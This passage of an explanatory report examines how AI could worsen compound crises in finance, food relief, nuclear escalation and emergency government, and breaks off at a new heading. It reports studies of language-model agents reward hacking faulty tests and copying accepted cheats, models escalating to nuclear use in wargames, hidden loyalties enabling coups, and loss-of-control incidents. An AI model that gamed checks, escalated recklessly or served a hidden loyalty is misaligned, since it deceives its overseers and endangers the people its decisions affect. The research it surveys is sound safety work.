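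In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and central banks, also warned about financial firms depending on a few AI suppliers and trading in the same way. The Bank of England added in 2025 that AI trading systems might learn that crises are profitable and act in ways that make crises more likely. AI has not clearly caused any financial crisis so far. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that authorities build their own AI systems and expertise, because supervisors can do little about a crisis that lasts an hour if they need a day to understand the market.

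*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested AI traders in a simulated market for a single asset. Replacing random traders with language models kept the price closer to the asset's true value when the models had accurate information. The researchers then gave every model the same false commentary, claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. In a separate test of seven models, the more capable ones tended to behave more alike.

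The commentary told the models to trade on the lower value, so part of the result shows only that they followed instructions. The researchers also ran each condition only three times. Even so, a false report of a crop failure could affect the grain market in a similar way if every government's purchasing software read it and none checked the harvest.

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) is closer to relief work because it simulates AI agents that book freight. The agents' first choices were extremely similar, but prices, capacity and ratings changed in response, and whether the choices stayed similar depended on the market's setup. The paper also describes an experiment in which language models kept making similar choices even when they would have earned more by choosing differently, while people learned to differ. This could cause problems if fifty relief convoys each asked an AI for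 the best road out of the same port.

### How cheating spreads among AI agents

AI agents that share their work can also copy bad methods from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents, each a separate language model session. Every agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. Agents were told to report a task they could not complete and not to tailor their code to the tests. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

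Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and 7 per cent of its agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's code and whether an automated check had accepted it. In the first round, before the file contained any code, 33 per cent cheated. A follow-up experiment traced the increase to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Once the file contained an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of the agents that read it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that had only honest work to read.

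Catching a cheat reduced cheating but did not stop it. In one experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96 to 68 per cent. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then read them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent if the file marked it as accepted.

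Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could read the work of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid set one agent to cheat in every round and 64 to submit honest code, and no work was labelled "accepted". When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three more rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share was only 12 per cent by the end. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. In a smaller experiment, cheating did carry over to a new problem in the same conversation. There, 70 per cent of agents that had read an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had not.

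This is strong evidence that one accepted cheat can spread through a group of agents, but weaker evidence about crisis management. Every task was a programming problem that could not be passed without cheating, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat. But in another study that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the model that does best on one task may not do best on another.

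Relief agencies can face impossible targets too. Suppose a central system rejects any plan that leaves a district without its full food ration, but there isn't enough food for every district. An AI agent could pass the check by counting the same shipment twice. If other agents copied the method, the system's records would show enough food everywhere. Chinese officials produced a similar result when they competed to report huge harvests before the famine. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. For food aid, the equivalent might be an unannounced count of the sacks in a warehouse.

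### How efficient planning can use up reserves

The harm from a shared failure depends partly on how much spare food, equipment and staff remains. Planners often set their safety stock, the extra they keep in case of surprises, in proportion to the usual error in their forecasts. Supply chain software that makes those forecasts more accurate can therefore reduce reserves.

For example, a region might use 1,000 tonnes of food a month, with a standard forecast error of 200 tonnes. If the errors follow a bell curve, it needs about 330 tonnes of safety stock to have enough food in 95 per cent of months. If AI halves the error, 165 tonnes gives the same protection and costs less to store. But if a port closes for nine days and 300 tonnes fail to arrive, the old reserve would cover the gap, while the new one would run out after five days. The forecast error was measured in ordinary months, so it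 didn't account for port closures. If every region had cut its stock similarly, none would have much to lend.

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam describe a general trade-off between efficiency and adaptability. A system whose parts all work together on one task can do that task on a large scale, but it has fewer ways to respond to anything unexpected. They make a theoretical argument and do not estimate how much spare capacity a food system loses when it becomes more efficient.

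Direct measurements of how much AI planning has reduced stocks are hard to find. The computer-chip shortage of 2021, which AI did not cause, provides better evidence of how much reserves help. The US Commerce Department found that the typical manufacturer's stock of important chips fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Toyota had asked some suppliers to hold two to six months' supply of chips. This reserve kept its production going for several months in early 2021 while several rivals were making cuts, but the shortage outlasted the reserve, and Toyota had to cut output sharply that September.

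Better planning doesn't always reduce reserves. The World Food Programme's software, for example, can add to stocks by recommending larger purchases at harvest time. A government could require its software to keep a minimum reserve, however unlikely a shortage seems. It would have to pay for that reserve every year, possibly for decades before needing it.

### Better accuracy, quick repairs and fallbacks

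A shared model may be worth the extra risk if it is more accurate. It can learn from every region's data, which helps when no single region has had many crises. In the ten-region example, suppose sharing a model halves each region's risk to 2.5 per cent. The average number of failures falls from 0.5 to 0.25, but all ten regions now fail together in one crisis out of forty. The shared model halves the expected harm if total failure is ten times as bad as one region failing, but increases it if total failure is more than twenty times as bad.

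If many regions rely on the same AI model, its mistakes could easily cause a widespread food crisis, because ten regions that fail together have nobody to ask for help. This is less likely with local flood warnings, where a mistake on one river may do little harm elsewhere, so the case for everyone using the best model is stronger there.

Even a total failure would not necessarily threaten humanity's survival. Sienicki and Sienicki point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that people live in many different places and circumstances, and that some could adapt after an unprecedented disaster. Anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction has to explain why intervention and recovery would also fail. Shared failures mainly raise the chance that a catastrophe becomes global. They would raise the chance of extinction further if they also destroyed the seeds, tools or knowledge that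 survivors needed.

A shared model also has the advantage that its developer can correct an error everywhere at once. The CrowdStrike outage shows that this works only if the computers can still receive the correction. Someone also has to notice the error, and a bad food allocation is less obvious than a crashed computer. If a model underestimated hunger in fishing villages, the first sign might be deaths several weeks later. If every region used that model, there would be no conflicting estimate from another system that might prompt someone to check. Sending each update to a single region first would limit the damage, and CrowdStrike began releasing its updates in stages after the outage.

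Using two different models helps only as far as their errors differ. If five regions used one model and five used another, with independent errors, the chance of total failure would fall from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent. If the errors had the average correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured, the chance would fall only to about 2.1 per cent. A different kind of model may help more than a second language model. Nigeria's flood scheme, for example, uses both a conventional river model and Google's AI. The two may fail for different reasons, though an error in the weather forecasts could still make both wrong.

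Manual fallbacks can protect against failures that would stop any software, such as a long power cut. During the CrowdStrike outage, many hospitals kept treating patients by switching to paper records. A relief office could do something similar if it had printed lists of households and warehouses, and staff who had recently practised using them. But the lists go out of date and the practice takes working days, so managers may be tempted to cut both if the software never seems to fail. In the ten-region example, a shared system has a 60 per cent chance of getting through ten crises without a failure.

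## Does AI advice make war more likely when a crisis leaves little time to decide?

A war could turn a compound crisis into a global catastrophe within weeks. In a trade model by Jehn and colleagues, most countries lost between half and all of their food imports because of the cooling after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. Governments already use AI to speed up military decisions, and language models often make nuclear threats in simulated crises. But the language models' choices depend heavily on the rules of the simulation and the wording of the question, and there is little evidence of how their advice would affect leaders in a real crisis.

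### Do hunger and disease lead to war?

In November 1970 a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. The government's slow relief effort deepened resentment of its rule there, and the following March the army attacked supporters of Bengali self-rule. About ten million people fled to India, where cholera spread through the refugee camps. By December India and Pakistan were at war. The cyclone, the refugee crisis and the cholera put pressure on both governments, but the political conflict began before the cyclone and might have led to war without it.

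Most research on hunger and conflict examines riots and civil wars, and researchers disagree about how much drought and food shortages contribute to them. The evidence that drought and food shortages cause wars between states is even weaker, partly because such wars are too rare for good statistics. The evidence that war disrupts food supplies is much stronger, and includes the recent wars in Ukraine and the Middle East.

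A compound crisis could also make an existing dispute harder to manage. A cabinet dealing with an epidemic and a food shortage has less time to investigate a border incident, and it may know less than usual about conditions across the border. An export ban meant to protect shoppers at home might look to a hungry neighbour like an attempt to starve it. These effects are plausible, but nobody has measured how much they add to the risk of war.

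Leaders who are short of time may turn to AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the US military relied on an AI-based system in its war against Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. No government is known to want a language model to decide on a nuclear attack. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of that decision. AI could still influence the decision through the assessments and options that reach the leader.

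### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have studied how language models handle a crisis by having them play wargames, where each model makes decisions for one side of an invented conflict. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) used copies of the same model in each simulation to run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 kinds of action that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated to more forceful actions, though nuclear attacks were rare. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 that had not had the usual training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer.

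Those models are now out of date. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, and those that reasoned more were no safer.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had committed. The table shows how often each model reached a given level of escalation, counting both sides when it played itself, and how often it beat the other models.

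| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the level of limited nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of threatening all-out nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Games won without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Games won with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

At least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. That may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because the game ranks a threat of all-out attack above limited use, so a side that only made the threat would also be counted. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. It reached that level twice, both times because of a rule that sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to imitate accidents.

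GPT-5.2 changed most when it faced a deadline. In games without a deadline, it rarely went beyond nuclear posturing and lost every game against another model. It reached the level of nuclear use every time it had a deadline, including in two contests over resources, the scenario closest to a dispute in a food crisis. A government that tested the model only in scenarios without deadlines would have judged it cautious, which is worrying for crisis advice. But only some scenarios had deadlines, and other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

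No model ever chose any of the game's eight concessions, which ranged from a small gesture to complete surrender. Threats seldom worked; after a nuclear-level action, the other side de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

The rules of the game probably explain some of this. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and a side with a big enough lead won. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but the winner did not have to feed the survivors or govern a ruined country, so a player playing only for the score had little reason to concede.

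League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, used a game with looser rules and got a very different result. The two analysts, who work at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, let AI players set their own goals and describe their moves freely. The players, acting for two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute, avoided war, and did so again after one state received new weapons. When the analysts told that state to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. The analysts ran each version only a few times, and their setup differed from Payne's in at least two ways, so they can't tell whether the assigned goal, the free choice of moves or something else caused the different result. Their result is still a good reason not to treat Payne's 95 per cent as a fixed property of language models.

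### A few words can change the advice

Instructions can make the models less likely to escalate. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with one small model. They added an instruction of fewer than 50 words asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted. Its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent, and it stopped choosing nuclear actions. Reducing the randomness of the model's answers almost to zero cut the score by 48 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But they tested only one model and did not measure whether the simulated countries still achieved their goals when they escalated less. The same sensitivity to instructions also means that a hurried official could accidentally make a model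 more aggressive.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that a model's advice could change with the language used. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on its last move against an opponent that could not retaliate. In one version, the country was certain to win without a launch, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese runs. When an English prompt also told the model to reason in English, the rate rose to 93 per cent. When it told the model to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent, and the model's reasoning often mentioned moral costs that the prompt had left out.

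Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. In the game, launching guaranteed victory at no risk. The launch rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would recommend a real attack, but they show that a seemingly harmless instruction can change a model's answer.

In the largest test, which asked for advice on real countries, Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, half of them about escalation. Less than 2 per cent of each model's escalation answers recommended using nuclear weapons, but 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model, recommended threatening nuclear force. When the researchers added sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike, nuclear recommendations became significantly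 more common in three of the models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

The models' answers were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, with the options in random order, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of questions. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, and five aides each ask it separately, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one aide will get that recommendation. A minister who already favours a threat could then pick out that answer as expert support.

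The models' advice also varied by country. On average, they recommended a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. This gap may reflect real differences in policy. In an earlier test, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), models often recommended more forceful action for the United States and Britain than for China and Russia. The two tests used different models and options, so a government could not rely on either to predict how a newer model would advise it.

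Researchers have several explanations for the escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the models learn from public writing on nuclear strategy, which is mostly about threats and resolve. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely appear in the training data. League and Dawson suspect that the goals of the game caused the escalation instead. Both explanations could be right, and the first suggests changing what the models learn, the second what officials ask them to achieve.

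### How do human experts compare?

Payne's study and the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues have no human players, so neither can show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with teams of experts simulated separately by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the game, the teams advised an American president during a naval crisis with China near Taiwan. They then had to plan a response after a new American AI weapon misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia.

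GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models matched the experts less closely. They were more aggressive than the experts in some choices and more cautious in others. All three models were more likely than the experts to order American forces to hold fire unless attacked, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets.

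The simulated teams were poor at disagreeing, and their discussions had what the paper calls a "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their decisions. A leader who asked a model to imitate a room of advisers might therefore get the same opinion from all of them. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) lists groupthink, along with speed and perception, as one of three things that AI would affect in an urgent crisis.

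Human players are an imperfect standard too. There is no real case to compare their choices with, because nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other. Players also know that nobody will die, and League and Dawson add that games push people towards action more than real life does. The best available comparison also used models that are now several generations old, so it can't establish whether today's models are more or less cautious than experts.

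In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, ran crisis games with experienced human players, which can show how leaders might react to a rival's AI. Its paper *Algorithmic Stability* concludes that the balance of AI capability between rivals is unlikely to affect how risky they think the crisis is in terms of escalation. But leaders could misjudge that risk, particularly if they don't know how a rival's software will respond.

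### Would a human in charge catch a mistake?

Keeping a human in charge protects against bad advice only if that person sometimes rejects it. Rivera and colleagues warned that leaders might come to carry out an AI system's proposals with very little thought, which would leave the system effectively in control. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, makes that outcome more likely.

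*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People who knew a little about AI were more likely to trust it too much than those who knew a lot, a pattern similar to beginners' overconfidence.

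Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier trials, where participants had a guide for checking the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. These are percentages of all the easier trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

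Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This would make ignoring correct advice a more common error than following incorrect advice. But the figure is probably too high because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include every easier trial with AI advice. It would then count people as rejecting the advice even if they had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

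The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging and may be due to their training, although the study can't prove that. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. That is sensible if the testing was good, but if senior officers wrongly describe a system as well tested, trained staff may follow its mistakes.

The experiment is also much simpler than a real crisis, because cadets could compare an aircraft's wings with a picture, while a president has no such reference for judging whether a rival is bluffing. The harder trials hid more of the aircraft as well as allowing less time, so it remains uncertain how much time pressure alone worsens people's ability to reject bad advice.

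An invented example shows why the AI's accuracy matters as much as the person's judgement. An officer deciding alone gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong. With AI advice, the officer follows half of the correct advice that would fix a mistake, and either 8 or 18 per cent of the wrong advice that would cause one. The table shows how many decisions the officer then gets wrong.

| | Follows 8% of wrong advice | Follows 18% of wrong advice |
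|---|---|---|
| AI is wrong 2% of the time | 52 | 54 |
| AI is wrong 40% of the time | 99 | 135 |

In familiar conditions, the advice nearly halves the number of mistakes, whether the officer is critical or trusting. If an unfamiliar crisis makes the AI wrong 40 per cent of the time, the critical officer gains almost nothing from it, and the trusting officer makes more mistakes than they would alone. Years of good advice can also make people less critical. According to a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, people make more errors from trusting a system uncritically when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

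To reject bad advice, a leader needs enough time to question it and information from another source. Approval by a second official adds little protection if both officials have read the same AI summary. Putting a human in charge also helps little if that person has ten seconds to approve a recommendation and no way to check it.

### Could AI slow escalation?

People have overruled military computer systems both rightly and wrongly. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Kahn and colleagues note that the ship's computer system had correctly identified the plane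 as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

AI could compare an alarm with other evidence in seconds. Suppose a warning system gives one false alarm a year and a second system wrongly confirms one false alarm in a hundred. Leaders will face a confirmed false alarm about once a century if the two systems' errors are independent, but if both systems rely on the same faulty sensor, leaders could face one almost every year.

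Militaries rarely publish tests of such checks, so it is hard to judge how well AI would perform them. In the Global Challenges Foundation's report *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, Garcia (2026) argues that adding AI to nuclear warning and command systems would instead make false alarms more likely and leave less time for human judgement, but also gives no test results.

A model that predicted a rival's reaction could also stop a leader from making a threat that would backfire. In Payne's games without a deadline, Claude's predictions were off by an average of only 85 points on a scale that ran up to 1,000. But the models could be badly wrong when a deadline changed their rival's behaviour. In one game, Gemini lost after predicting that GPT-5.2 would hold back, even though it had noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real attack. The epidemic models had a similar weakness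 when cases suddenly rose. Payne's models were also predicting one another, and human leaders may be harder to predict.

Models did not always act more cautiously when they identified the danger. In one game, Claude noted that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. In another, it described a dangerous spiral and then escalated sharply, on the grounds that backing down would make it look weak.

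AI could be more useful as an opponent in training, well before a crisis. *Playing the Adversary* (National Security Institute, 2026) describes a wargame in which 15 NATO defence attachés and other senior military representatives responded to an Arctic crisis while ChatGPT played Russia. The instructions required the model to consider Russia's priorities, its institutions and the risk of escalation before each move. Officers can use such a game to think through reactions they had not expected, then discuss whether a real Russian government would have behaved that way.

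Some evidence suggests that AI can propose alternatives to the options given to a leader. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions and let the models reject every listed answer and propose their own. The models did so in 19 per cent of the answers on escalation and 39 per cent of the others. Most of their proposals combined or adjusted the listed options. Of the 12 that differed most from a model's usual answer, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force. On arms control, every such proposal was for conditional cooperation, in which a country keeps its side of an agreement as long as others do. An official who offers a model only a yes-or-no choice would not see these proposals.

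Faster analysis could give leaders more time to think. If a leader has 30 minutes to respond and analysis takes 20 of them, software that does the analysis in 2 minutes leaves 28 for the decision instead of 10. But if the rival's forces also speed up and the deadline shrinks to 12 minutes, the leader is back to 10. Governments could protect the extra time by agreeing in advance to consult each other over a hotline before responding to an ambiguous incident.

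## Can a society take back control from an emergency AI system?

A government can stop using a bad AI system only while it has the will and the means to manage without it. A system adopted in an emergency might stay in use afterward because leaders like the power it gives them, because nobody remembers how to do the work by hand, or because food and electricity supplies would stop without it.

### Losses that nobody can undo

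*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a disaster catastrophic if humanity eventually recovers from it and existential if humanity never does. A tyranny that nobody could ever remove would be existential even if everyone survived it. People can work out what went wrong after a recoverable disaster and build better safeguards, but they get no second attempt after a permanent loss. The formula based on Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' three layers of defence measures only the chance of extinction, so a system could do well on it and still leave people permanently without control of their own affairs.

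Small chances of permanently losing control add up over repeated emergencies. Suppose that each time a government adopts an emergency AI system, there is a 5 per cent chance that it never gives the system up. After ten emergencies, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one system has become permanent. Anyone who examined only one of those emergencies would still most likely find a system that saved lives and was then withdrawn.

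### Do governments give emergency powers back?

Nine out of ten national constitutions provide for a state of emergency, which usually shifts power from parliament and the courts to the government and limits some civil rights. In the spring of 2020 alone, 99 governments declared one. Most declarations are lawful. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations and classed 115, or 13 per cent, as unlawful. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to violate their constitutions.

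By contrast, *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that during the pandemic, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies. The risk of unlawful behaviour was also higher in countries with better rule of law and in those with more permissive emergency provisions. Trusted governments may find it easier to break the rules when people are frightened, although a comparison between countries can't establish that this was the reason. Whatever the reason, a good record in normal times is weak assurance that a government will follow the rules in a global emergency.

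*When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so if a democracy had a 5 per cent chance of eroding in a normal year, an emergency would raise it to about 8 per cent. The paper compares an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness as well as make it worse, so emergencies may not have caused all of the difference. A later version of the study, *Autocratization by Decree*, argues that emergency powers suit leaders who want to weaken democracy because using them still looks constitutional.

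Leaders can sometimes expand their powers without formally declaring an emergency. *This Time is Different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) found that many governments used the first wave of COVID-19 as a pretext to restrict the media, and that many used executive decrees as a substitute for declaring an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute says that presidential orders in India amounted to undeclared rule by decree. A government could also introduce an AI system by decree or buy one under an ordinary contract, and the end of a state of emergency would then have no effect on the system.

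Governments can also find new uses for data they collect in an emergency. Singapore's ministers had promised that data from its contact-tracing programme, TraceTogether, would be used only to trace infections. In January 2021, when nearly four in five residents had joined, the government told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case. Existing criminal law already gave the police that power. After a public outcry, parliament limited police access to seven kinds of serious crime. In 2023 the government wound the programme down and deleted the data, apart from the records in the murder case.

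Singapore eventually withdrew its contact-tracing system. By then most people had been vaccinated and the country could easily manage without it. A country could not so easily manage without a system that decided who received food.

### What if rulers no longer need people to obey?

Even dictators have needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and sometimes those people have refused. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners seized power and planned an assault on the Russian parliament building. Elite troops refused to carry it out, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

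They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to the leader rather than the law. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that appear to serve everyone. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at tasks such as hacking and planning.

An emergency food system would help such a group. Some local officials ignored illegal grain trading during China's famine, but software that tracked every sack would flag it unless programmed not to. A ruler could also use the software to cut a rebellious province's rations without having to persuade thousands of clerks to let their neighbours starve.

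The argument is about future AI. Nobody has yet carried out a coup in this way, and governments still rely on people to police the streets and repair the machines. AI systems can also refuse orders. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train them not to assist a coup, outside experts to check them for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to share access to the most capable ones. An AI system that reliably refused might be a stronger check than a frightened clerk, but only if the ruler could not replace it with an obedient one. The rules for an emergency system should therefore settle in advance who may change its software, and require more than one institution to approve any change.

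### Can people still do the work?

Grey and Segerie use the term "enfeeblement" for what happens when people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopies, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors got worse at working without AI after using it.

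In that study, published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared 795 colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with 648 that they did without AI in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients or the season could account for some of the drop.

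A more recent trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
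|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically clear change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had AI. After they lost it, they were not clearly better or worse than at the start.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is uncertain enough to allow a fall to about 23 per cent, which would be nearly as large a loss as the Polish one. AI also did not measurably help these doctors, so they may have had little reason to rely on it. Some loss of skill after a few months of AI use is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak.

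Pilots may be a closer comparison for emergency managers, because both have to keep track of a changing situation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with less automation than they were used to. Their hand-flying held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as working out where the aircraft was without the computer's map. If relief work is similar, staff who lost their software would still know how to load a lorry but might struggle to decide which of forty districts should get it.

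Direct measurements of skill loss among relief workers are hard to find. There is reason to expect it to be worse for them than for doctors, who may do several colonoscopies a week and can notice and correct a decline. An official might face only one national food emergency in a career, and if software handled it, the official would never gain experience managing one.

### When switching off the system does harm

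The Michigan hospital could turn off its sepsis model during the pandemic because nurses and doctors were still watching the patients. If a system runs the only working supply of food or power, leaders have to compare the harm from leaving it on with the harm from turning it off.

Suppose a faulty system would kill 100,000 people if it kept running, a sound one would kill nobody, and switching off either one would kill *H* people. Leaders who want to minimise expected deaths should switch the system off only if they think the probability of a fault is greater than *H*/100,000. This threshold rises as the country loses its alternatives to the system, because switching it off would then kill more people.

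| | Deaths from switching off (*H*) | Probability of a fault needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| First year, old staff and records still in place | 1,000 | 1% |
| Fifth year, half of the staff gone | 20,000 | 20% |
| Fifteenth year, nobody can run it by hand | 90,000 | 90% |

In the first year, a slight suspicion is enough to justify shutting the AI down, but by the fifteenth, leaders have to be almost certain. This can happen even if the AI doesn't resist shutdown and no one intends it. Each decision to leave the system running might be correct at the time, even though the country should never have let *H* grow so large.

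*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) examines the extreme case, in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In some such incidents, an AI system deliberately works against people. Others are accidents, including what Gruetzemacher calls "slow capture", in which institutions depend more on AI every year while human skills fade and oversight weakens.

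To contain such a system, authorities would have to cut off what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. The mildest measures affect at most one data centre. Stronger ones shut down parts of the internet or whole cloud regions, which could interrupt supply chains within days. The most extreme shut down power and production, and would probably disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes using each measure only when the incident has done, or threatens to do, about as much damage as the shutdown would.

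The paper's main recommendation is to make shutdown less harmful in advance, by protecting supplies of food and medicine and building spare power capacity. This would keep *H* low in the table. Leaders are more likely to shut the system down in time if they know people will still have food. A hostile AI system might also be less likely to attempt a takeover if it expected leaders to carry out a shutdown. Other proposals would make robots stop working unless people regularly renewed their authorisation, and would give power stations physical off switches that no software could override. Two people would have to be present to restart a power station.

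Many of these measures would be useful in any disaster, which makes them easier to justify. But nobody has tested the paper's framework, even in a simulation. The paper also leaves out how authorities would detect and confirm an incident, and says little about how countries would coordinate a shutdown.

One of its design rules fits an emergency system poorly. Gruetzemacher wants automatic circuit breakers that disconnect an AI system when something goes wrong or when the breaker itself fails. Stock exchanges use similar breakers, and American exchanges halted trading for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020. Investors can wait 15 minutes, but a city's water pumps may not be able to stop safely. To fail safely, a system running food, water or power would have to hand control to people or to a simpler system that can keep supplies moving.

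### Could control slip away gradually?

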